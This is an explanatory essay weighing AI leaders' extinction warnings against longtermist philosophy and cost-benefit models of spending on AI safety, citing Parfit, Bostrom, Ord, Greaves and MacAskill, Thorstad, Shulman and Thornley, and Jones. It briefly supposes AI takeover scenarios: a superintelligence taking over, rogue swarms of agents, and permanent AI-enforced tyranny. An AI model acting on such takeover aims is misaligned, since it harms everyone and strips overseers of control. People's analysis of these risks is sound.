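Several leaders gave the warning before they had a product like ChatGPT to sell, so it did not begin as advertising. Musk was making cars and rockets in 2014 when he likened developing AI to summoning a demon. In February 2015, ten months before he and Musk helped to found OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The warning was still useful to Musk and Altman, because it gave researchers and donors a reason to support a new laboratory that promised to be careful.

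Some employees have accepted a financial loss, or the risk of one. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the frontier labs were "gambling with our lives". According to NDTV, he left before his equity had vested, as one of the largest stock-market listings in history approached.

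These departures are strong evidence that people inside the labs believe the danger is real, but much weaker evidence that the executives do, since they stayed. Hubinger also stayed at Anthropic, but he publicly backed Coxon, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". That sentence is unlikely to have been marketing, given that the prospectus was due to appear a few weeks later.

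Gates says that executives are more afraid in private than they admit. If so, they are understating the danger in public, which is the opposite of what we would expect if their warnings were marketing. His claim is second-hand and hard to check, though it fits Hendrycks's account of leaders who kept their worries private until the 2023 statement. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Both accounts could be true, since an executive could fear AI and still lobby to weaken a rule that would slow his company down.

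Anthropic tells investors that its technology might threaten humanity, but the draft prospectus that Reuters saw gave no figure for spending on safety. The company had said earlier in September that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. Some safety research needs little computing power, so this is not a full measure of effort, but it is still a small share given that warning.

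Even a purely selfish warning could be true. A company that makes smoke alarms profits when people fear fire, but its profits don't change how often houses burn down. The same applies to reassurances from Huang, who sells the chips that AI companies need, and Andreessen, who invests in those companies. Both gain if the public thinks AI is safe. If a financial interest made a claim false, it would be false both that AI threatens humanity and that it does not, which is impossible. Incentives affect how far to trust a person's word, but people can learn from the attack on Hugging Face without trusting Amodei or Altman.

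## The philosophical case for putting existential risk first

Even if the danger from AI is real, existential risk should not necessarily come before malaria, poverty or climate change. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* points out that money and talent are limited, so putting the distant future first leaves less of both for present problems. Some philosophers, many of them at Oxford, think the sacrifice is worthwhile because of how much humanity would lose if it had no future.

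### From Parfit's three outcomes to longtermism

Near the end of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and he expected most people to say that the bigger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. With today's population, that war would kill about 7.9 billion people, and a war that killed everyone would kill only 80 million more. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the smaller one could rebuild, and civilisation might then last another billion years.

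Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, quantified this argument. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for about a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save an expected 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or 100 million. Bostrom considered this estimate cautious because it leaves out space settlement and conscious machines. He proposed a rule called "maxipok", under which people who want to help humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe.

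In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. He put the chance of one from AI alone at one in ten, compared with one in a thousand for climate change and one in ten thousand for all natural risks together. These are one careful person's judgements, and he had far less evidence for his estimate for AI than for his estimate for asteroids.

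Ord and his colleague William MacAskill had earlier founded effective altruism, a charitable movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary, 2023) reports that the movement began with poverty in poor countries and animals in factory farms, and that groups connected with it came to direct more than $400 million a year. Some members then concluded that they could do more good by helping people who do not exist yet, and they call themselves longtermists. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) describes a mild form of their view, in which the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time.

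Greaves and MacAskill defend a much bolder version in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. By the far future they mean everything after, say, the next hundred years. The claim doesn't mention AI or extinction. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney allow that some other kind of action might be better than reducing the risks from technology, though most of its benefits would also have to come in the far future. So the argument for putting existential risk first needs premises about what people can do as well as about what matters.

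### The premises and the numbers

The full argument has five premises:

1. The future could contain vastly more people than are alive now.
2. Their lives count as much as ours.
3. There is a substantial risk of losing that future this century.
4. People can reduce the risk.
5. Expected value should guide the choice between causes.

If they are all true, and the numbers are large enough, reducing existential risk does more good than any ordinary charity.

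Greaves and MacAskill test this against one of the best ordinary charities they know of, which distributes bednets to prevent malaria. It saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives for every $100. They then estimate what the same $100 would achieve in three areas of existential risk.

For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction within a century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would cut that risk by at least a hundredth. The spending would therefore lower the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵. Each $100 is one ten-millionth of that sum, so it lowers the probability by at least 10⁻¹². Multiplying this by the expected number of future lives gives the expected number of lives saved per $100.

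Nobody knows that number, so they use three estimates. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, which assumes some chance that people will settle space or create conscious machines. Their lowest is 10¹⁴, or 10 billion lives per century for a million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical mammal species. Thornley's *Summary* of the paper reaches the same figure from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts for the Earth's remaining billion years.

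| Expected lives saved per $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finding the remaining large asteroids** | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| **Strengthening health systems against pandemics** | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| **Making AI safer** | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| **Bednets (near-term benefits only)** | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the main estimate, even the asteroid search beats bednets by a factor of 12 million, but on the lowest estimate only AI safety work beats them. This is awkward because the figure for AI has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers can count asteroids and a space agency knows what its telescopes cost, but Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, and the 1% figure is their own guess.

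### Whether future people count

Economists often discount the future, giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. They do this partly for practical reasons, since people may be richer by then or may not be there to enjoy it. Longtermists object only to pure time preference, which gives a life less weight merely because of its date. At 1% a year, a life 500 years from now would count for less than a hundredth of a life today, and a steady population lasting forever would count for only about as much as the same population over 100 years without discounting. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest rate would defeat their argument, but point out that almost all moral philosophers reject pure time preference. In one survey of economists who study discounting, though, only 38% of respondents agreed that the rate of pure time preference should be zero.

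A person can reject discounting and still deny that preventing billions of future lives makes extinction worse. On a person-affecting view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Extinction would then be terrible for the people it killed but not bad for those who were never born, because they would never exist.

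80,000 Hours' *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism* raises the question of whether being brought into existence can benefit someone. The world wars led to a baby boom, so some people exist only because the wars happened, and it is hard to say whether the wars were good for them. Someone who finds that question senseless will probably doubt that preventing extinction benefits people who would otherwise never be born.

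Taken too far, this view also has odd results. Most of the harm from climate change will fall on people born long after today's politicians have died. Any serious climate policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so different people will live with its effects. If an outcome is bad only when it is worse for a particular person, nobody in 2200 could complain that we had ruined the climate, because they would not have been born under a better policy. Greaves and MacAskill take this as a reason not to let such views decide what governments owe the future.

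They also have a reply for people who are not convinced. If a superintelligence took over and filled the galaxy with conscious machines, or a dictator used AI to make his rule permanent, the future population would still be huge. What we do now could affect how well those beings live, and most person-affecting views accept that this matters.

The reply works for only some of the dangers that technology leaders describe, such as a permanent tyranny. If an AI killed everyone and left behind machines that felt nothing, no population would remain whose lives could go better or worse, and the original objection would apply in full. A person-affecting thinker therefore has more reason to worry about AI that entrenches a dictator than about the long-run effects of AI that kills us all. The deaths themselves still count on every view, and they may be enough to justify a large effort.

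### Whether we can know what helps

Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future. They could have done enormous good by encouraging science, but they would probably have spread Christianity instead, perhaps by force. Our own best plans for the year 3000 may look just as misguided to the people living then, a worry philosophers call cluelessness.

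A trip to the shops can change who is born centuries later, but nobody can predict whether the change will be for the better, so this possibility gives no reason to go or stay at home. Greaves and MacAskill argue that safety research is different because it has an intended effect and is more likely to achieve it than to do the opposite. They also think the benefits remain large under quite pessimistic assumptions. In their example where AI safety work does less good than bednets, they assume only 10¹⁴ future lives, a 0.001% chance of catastrophe, and spending that removes only 0.001% of that risk, which gives 0.001 lives per $100. They consider this combination of assumptions unreasonable but concede that others disagree.

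This is a good answer to the objection that the effect is small, but a weaker one to the objection that it may be negative. A longtermist could reasonably have supported OpenAI in 2015 as a careful alternative to other developers, yet its release of ChatGPT made the AI race much faster.

If $1 billion has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by a certain amount and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected benefit is a tenth of what it would be if success were certain. On the lowest estimate, that would still leave AI work far ahead of bednets. If the two percentages are reversed, the money does harm on average, and the larger the future, the greater the harm. Even multiplying by 10²⁴ therefore doesn't show whether the money is well spent unless we know whether it is more likely to lower the risk or raise it.

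One response to cluelessness is to pay for research into which efforts work, or to save the money until the answer is known. Greaves and MacAskill think both options strengthen their case, but they still name cluelessness as one of its three weakest points, along with their cost-effectiveness figures and the treatment of tiny probabilities.

### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives on average, a thousand times as many as the safe option, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die without saving anyone. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always prefers such gambles once the payoff is large enough, and many of them take fanaticism as a sign that expected value fails when probabilities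 are very small.

Fanaticism is surprisingly hard to avoid. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a long series of gambles that begins with a good result for certain. Each later gamble is very slightly less likely to pay off than the one before, but has a much bigger prize. Each step looks sensible, but anyone who takes them all ends up preferring a minute chance of an immense prize to the certainty they started with. To avoid this, they must at some point refuse a slightly lower chance of winning no matter how much bigger the prize becomes, which looks excessively timid.

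The puzzle may not matter for governments, because the probabilities they face are not that small. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumptions, spending $1 billion on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. People wear a helmet to cycle 35 miles, which carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and few would call that fanatical. But at the same rate per dollar, a private donor's gift of $10,000 would have only about a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. The one-in-100-million reduction in risk in Bostrom's example is also well below the cyclist's risk, so his example is more open to the objection than a realistic government programme would be.

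The main estimate of 10²⁴ lives also relies on small probabilities, because most of those lives come from slim chances that humanity spreads through space. Even a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way would contribute 10³² lives. Anyone troubled by this can use the lowest estimate, which assumes that nobody ever leaves the Earth, but the case then depends almost entirely on AI.

Even if all of this is right, doing the most good is not always a duty. Greaves and MacAskill argue that it becomes one when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and the action breaks no serious moral rule. This would apply to a donor choosing between charities. The argument would not justify atrocities for the sake of the future, because they think the rules against those are close to absolute and that there is almost always a harmless way to do about as much good.

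### How a high risk can weaken the case

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that the case for reducing existential risk often becomes weaker as the risk goes up, contrary to the usual assumption. He accepts expected value and counts future people in full, so he is objecting to longtermists on their own terms. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) starts from a simple model taken from Ord.

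Let v be the value of one century of human life, and let r be the chance of extinction in any century, which stays the same forever. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose people remove a fraction f of this century's risk, so that it falls from r to (1 − f)r, and later risks stay as they were. If humanity gets through this century, it gains the value of this one plus the expected value of the rest, which is v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. The action raises the chance of getting through by fr. Its value is

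fr × v/r = fv.

The risk cancels out because a higher r means there is more danger to remove but less future beyond it, since something else will probably kill everyone soon afterwards. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether that risk is 20% or 2%. Even removing all of it is worth no more than one century.

This greatly reduces Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives. Cutting the risk by a fixed probability a is worth av/r. With v at 10 billion lives per century and r at 20%, Bostrom's cut of 10⁻⁸ saves 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁰ ÷ 0.2 = 500 lives on average. His calculation treats humanity as if, after avoiding one catastrophe, it would survive for 10 million centuries. With a constant risk, even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long would require r to be below about two in a million. *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* describes a later paper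 in which Thorstad argues that leading models leave out morally relevant quantities and so inflate the value of reducing risk by many orders of magnitude.

But a century of human life is still enormously valuable. If Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion lowers the risk by 10⁻⁵, then on Thorstad's model with r at 20% it saves 500,000 lives, or 0.05 per $100. That is twice as good as bednets, though the gap is trivial when the inputs are guesses. If AI instead accounted for the whole 20% and the money removed 1% of that risk, it would save 100 million lives, or 10 per $100, which is 400 times as good as bednets. So the model eliminates the trillions but doesn't settle which cause should come first. That depends on how much risk a dollar removes, which is the number we have the least evidence for.

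Thorstad tests several assumptions that might support the larger figures. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, cutting a 20% risk by 10% is still worth only half a century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. He also considers cutting the risk by 10% in every future century at once, which is worth slightly more than half a century.

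### The time of perils

Assuming that the risk will fall over time makes the most difference to the case. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they learn to destroy themselves, and that those which survive it become safe. Amodei similarly describes powerful AI as humanity's rite of passage. If the danger is brief and a long safe period follows, surviving this century makes a vast future possible.

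Suppose the risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops permanently to a lower level, s. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s.

The first part covers the dangerous period and cannot exceed v. The second part covers the safe period and can be very large if s is tiny, but it shrinks quickly as N grows, because people who survive this century must also survive the other dangerous ones. The table shows what a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth if r is 20%.

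| Risk per century after the danger passes | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| **0.1%** | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| **0.01%** | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The reply therefore has to assume both that the danger will end soon and that the risk will then fall to a tiny fraction of its present level. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying each day. One faces this risk for a weekend, so she has strong reason to do all she can to survive. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever he does, so he might as well enjoy the time he has.

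He examines three reasons to expect the danger to pass and finds none convincing. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but neither explains how this would reduce the risk by so much or so quickly. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 economic model, richer societies spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. The model treats consumption as the source of danger, but the risks that worry people most come from new technology. It also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best possible way.

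The last reason concerns space settlement. Musk has given the survival of civilisation as a main reason for settling Mars. A colony there would help civilisation survive an asteroid strike, since one asteroid can't hit both planets. But Thorstad doubts that a few colonists could stop a superintelligence able to control the Earth. Ord puts natural risks at only one in ten thousand, so removing them would barely change the total existential risk.

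Thorstad sets aside a fourth possibility, the most important one for this debate, as too large for one paper. An aligned superintelligence might itself end the time of perils by preventing wars, plagues and the release of dangerous machines. That would make getting AI right extraordinarily valuable. But a system that could hold the risk near zero for thousands of centuries could also enforce its controllers' wishes for just as long. The safe period in the table is worth having only if the people in charge at its start are decent or can be replaced.

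Longtermists don't need to be sure that the danger will pass. Someone who gave a 10% chance to the most favourable case in the table, and otherwise expected constant risk, would value the same cut at about 16 centuries. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to think humanity very likely or very unlikely to survive for a billion years. The paper also suggests that the constant risk might be far lower than people assume.

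Beckstead's point is fair, because a constant risk of 20% per century makes survival for a billion years practically impossible, and nobody has good grounds for being that certain humanity won't last that long. But the case then depends again on a modest chance of a very good future, and the smaller that chance, the closer the argument gets to fanaticism. A lower constant risk also doesn't help a technology leader who thinks AI has a 10% or 20% chance of killing everyone. He has to assume a time of perils if he also wants to claim astronomical stakes. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, has since extended the model to more complicated patterns of risk and to cuts in risk that last for different lengths of time, so that others can see which assumptions matter most.

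### Where technology leaders come in

In August 2022 Musk shared a post about MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* and wrote, "This is a close match for my philosophy." Moskovitz's fortune funded Open Philanthropy, which Greaves and MacAskill described in 2021 as the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started a large longtermist fund in 2022. The fund collapsed with FTX that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

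Many leaders fear AI without being longtermists. The 2023 statement on extinction did not mention future generations, and Gates has given most of his charitable money to global health. Musk's endorsement of MacAskill's book doesn't commit him to strong longtermism, since the book defends the milder claim that the long-term future is one key priority among others.

The leaders' warnings mainly support the premise that the risk is substantial. Greaves and MacAskill needed only a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe. If the true figure were 10%, and $1 billion still prevented 1% of the catastrophes, every number in their row for AI would be a hundred times higher. On Thorstad's simple model, a warning would matter if it raised AI's share of the total risk, but not if it raised every risk equally. Greaves and MacAskill list Musk, Altman and Gates among the people concerned about superintelligence,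 but Musk had been recommending the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book since 2014, so treating his concern as separate evidence risks counting the same opinion twice.

Technology leaders who complain that governments act slowly give another reason to act soon. Investing money to donate later is pointless if the catastrophe comes first, even though a dollar that grows at 5% a year becomes about $17,000 in 200 years. If a dangerous system is six years away and a law takes ten years to pass and enforce, even a campaign that started today would leave four years without the law's protection. But this delay also makes the campaign less useful, because a law can't prevent a catastrophe that has already happened. If laws take that long, the argument favours technical research and voluntary pacing over lobbying, unless lobbying can also make governments act faster.

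The leaders' warnings also make it harder to call the problem neglected. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* argues that humanity's first priority should be to survive, and that many people don't yet see how much the danger has grown. Effective altruists usually judge a cause by its importance, neglectedness and tractability, which they can define so that the three multiply together:

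- Importance is the good that comes from solving a given share of the problem.
- Tractability is the share that a given percentage increase in resources would solve.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase that one extra dollar buys.

Multiplying a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good that an extra dollar does. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, Open Philanthropy was spending less than $30 million a year on AI risk, and the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind were small. They said that neglectedness was crucial to their argument, and that they weren't sure the argument would hold in a world that already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. The world still spends far less than that, but AI risk is no longer obscure, and chief executives have raised it at the UN Security Council.

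How much this matters depends on which model is right. Suppose an extra dollar does half as much good each time total spending doubles. Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate is that AI work does 4,000 times as much good as bednets, so spending could grow 4,000-fold before the advantage disappeared. Thorstad's model, with the same cautious assumptions, gives only a twofold advantage, which doubling spending would remove.

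Attention is also a poor measure of effort. A speech about extinction improves safety only if it leads someone to do useful work. Even as attention grows, safety work can fall further behind if new AI products raise the risk faster than that work lowers it.

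## Whether the case holds for people alive today

If AI might kill most of the people alive today, nobody needs a theory about future generations to want to prevent it. But living people's interests may justify much less than longtermists ask for, and may even be a reason to develop AI faster.

### Leaders' near-term and long-term reasons

Most of the leaders' warnings concern the next few years. Gates fears bioterrorism, Wang fears a handover to AI, Amodei fears a rogue swarm of agents, and Tallinn fears early extinction. These fears make sense even to someone who does not care about the distant future.

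Musk gives a long-term reason when he says that settling Mars would help civilisation survive. Amodei sometimes speaks in the same way. He opens his January essay with a film scene in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. Her question is about the fate of a species, which matters even to someone who will not live to see it.

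The fear of permanent tyranny is partly about people alive today and partly about people born later. A dictatorship that lasted 80 years would harm nearly everyone alive today as much as one that never ended, so its permanence matters mainly to people born later. If only living people count, extinction also loses its special status, and Parfit's war that kills 99% of people is about 99% as bad as the war that kills everyone.

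### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask how much the US government would spend on preventing catastrophes if it treated them as it treats road accidents and air pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI.

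They use Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17% chance of a global catastrophe, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. At least five people in nine would die in such an event. The average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, which they say is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

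Shulman and Thornley list measures the government could fund for a decade, such as monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, developing vaccines, strengthening nuclear agreements and paying for AI safety research. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe during that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They admit they do not fully defend their estimate of the reduction in risk. Instead, they ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

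In its simplest form, the calculation is short. If every American's risk of death falls by 0.1 percentage points, the measures save 0.001 × 330 million = 330,000 lives on average. At $10 million a life, that is worth $3.3 trillion, about eight times the cost. Shulman and Thornley get a smaller benefit because they make cautious assumptions:

1. Only five in nine Americans would die in the catastrophe, so the measures save about 181,500 lives.
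2. Each life is worth $7 million, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses. The total is then $1.27 trillion.
3. The government pays at once but gets the whole benefit ten years later. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion.

About 80% of this, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who were alive in 2025. The measures therefore pass the test even if foreigners and future generations count for nothing. On assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

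This is a good argument for preparing for pandemics, but it applies less to AI. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemise, about $300 billion is for biological threats and at most $10 billion is for AI. They also argue that the pandemic measures would be worthwhile just for preventing another Covid-19, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion.

The AI measures have to pass the test separately. If lowering the risk of catastrophe that decade by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, spending $10 billion on AI measures is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk by about one in 65,000. That requirement seems easy to meet, but nobody has measured whether safety research meets it. The $10 billion is affordable, since Anthropic alone had more revenue than that in one quarter of 2026.

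### The value of a statistical life

The $10 million figure is what economists call the value of a statistical life, not the price of a particular person. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. American agencies estimate this value mainly from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people directly what they would pay. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

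A sceptic could accept this method for road safety and still reject it for AI. Workers reveal how much they care about small risks, and employers' accident records show how large those risks are, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley multiply a well-studied price by a guess about how much risk their measures would remove, so their result is no more reliable than that guess.

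The method also breaks down when the risk is large. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates that if a life is valued at $10 million, an American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. This is more than the country's annual output per person, about $85,000. For a 10% chance the figure would be $1 million, which most people do not have. Shulman and Thornley's programme mostly avoids this problem because it would cost each American about $120 a year for ten years.

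Health economists often value a year of healthy life instead. At $100,000 a year, Shulman and Thornley's benefit falls to $412 billion, barely more than their upper limit on the cost. At $50,000, a threshold American researchers still often cite, the benefit would be about $206 billion and the package as a whole would fail the cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley object that this threshold dates from the mid-1990s and has not been adjusted for later inflation or income growth. They believe many of the individual measures would pass even at $50,000.

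The case also depends on how soon the danger would come. At a discount rate of 7%, a life saved in 50 years counts about 3% as much as a life saved today. A government that uses this rate has good reason to spend heavily only if the leaders are right that the danger is near.

Even a programme that passes the test may not be the best use of money. An American agency will spend millions of dollars to save a life, but bednets save one for about $4,000. If $1 billion of AI safety work lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, as Greaves and MacAskill cautiously assume, it saves an average of 80,000 of the 8 billion people alive today, at $12,500 each. Bednets would then save about three times as many lives for the same money.

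Those assumptions put the risk from AI at 0.1%. If it were 10% and the same money still removed a hundredth of it, each life would cost only $125 to save. AI safety work saves lives for less money than bednets once the risk exceeds about 0.3%. A donor who cares only about living people could therefore put AI first, but would need more confidence than a longtermist in the size of the risk and in what the money achieves.

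### How much Jones would spend

Jones compares AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. He admits that the comparison is limited and that few people think the Covid response was ideal.

In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk that arrives after ten years. His main case assumes that:

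- the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything;
- spending can remove at most half of it;
- one full year of national output would remove half of that removable part;
- the rest of an average American's life is worth 180 years of consumption.

On these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade. If the risk is 0.5%, the figure is 8.3%. According to *Preventing the terminator scenario*, an investment newsletter's summary of the paper, it falls to 5.9% if spending is less effective and rises to 29.5% if people also value their children's and grandchildren's lives. Jones also ran simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. In most of them, the best choice was to spend at least 1% of GDP a year, and the average was above 8%.

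Spending nothing is best when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. With Jones's other main assumptions, his formula gives an optimal spending level of zero once the risk falls below about 0.24%. This is partly because the model does not include cheap, neglected projects that the first few billion dollars could fund. If such projects exist, some spending would be worthwhile even at a lower risk.

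Jones is also much more pessimistic than Shulman and Thornley about how much spending can reduce the risk. In his main case, spending 1% of American GDP a year for ten years, or about $2.8 trillion, would lower the risk by only about 0.03 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect three times that reduction for a seventh of the money, though their programme also covers nuclear war and pandemics. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, quotes Jones as saying he cannot give exactly the right number.

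### Growth against survival

The spending model assumes that AI development goes ahead. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones asked when people should stop using AI altogether. He assumed that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a fixed chance of extinction for each year of use.

Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as δ × v is less than g, where δ is the yearly chance of extinction, v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, and g is yearly growth. In the United States v is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year.

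If δ is 1%, the cost is 6% and the benefit is 10%, so people should continue. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more, and they should stop when v reaches 10. How soon this happens depends on how much they gain from extra money:

| | 1% yearly risk | 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Each doubling of income adds the same benefit** | Use AI for 40 years, with a 33% chance of extinction | Stop at once |
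| **The benefit of extra income falls faster** | Use AI for 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction | Stop at once |

In the first row, people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. In the second row, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. Wellbeing is 6 today and even infinite wealth could raise it only to 7, so a person with these preferences would accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death in return for infinite wealth.

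Jones made up the yearly risks to illustrate the choice, and doubling the risk changes the answer from 40 years of AI to none. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to allow for economic growth without advanced AI and finds that this weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

A rich person gains little from more money but could gain a great deal from many more healthy years. Jones found that if AI also reduced mortality, people might reasonably accept a large risk of extinction.

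### Why living people might want superintelligence sooner

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this thought to everyone now alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live for about 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97%.

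The result of this calculation depends mostly on the assumption of very long lives. If success added only 20 years, giving people another 60 instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once, which suggests that they value later years less than the next few. Someone who thought 1,400 more years only twice as good as 40 would accept a risk of up to 50%.

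Bostrom does not recommend launching at a 97% risk. That calculation compares launching now with never launching, and people could instead wait while researchers made the system safer. Let P be the current chance of disaster and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the chance after a successful launch (1/1,400). Bostrom's model favours waiting as long as

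P > (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

His formula for the best launch date gives these waiting times:

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | None | None | 7 months |
| **20%** | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| **50%** | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| **80%** | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

The percentages in the top row are shares of the remaining risk. Very slow progress usually makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary.

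The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. It gives everyone a one-in-40 chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year. The actual figure is about 62 million (170,000 a day), because most people are young and will die decades from now. With a more realistic annual death rate of 0.85%, which allows for the population aging during the delay, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from eight months to about ten years. The risk at launch would then be about 7% instead of 19%.

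Bostrom's more elaborate versions discount later years, allow for better lives after the launch, and give less value to each extra year. These changes affect the length of the delay but not his general result. He also expects safety work to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly until that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. Amodei's proposal to spend an extra year or two on alignment could fit this advice if those years came late enough.

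### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI could kill him before he is 65. His reading is partly right, since many scenarios in Bostrom's paper favour reaching the capability sooner than companies otherwise would. But Bostrom also wants developers to be ready to slow down at the most dangerous stage.

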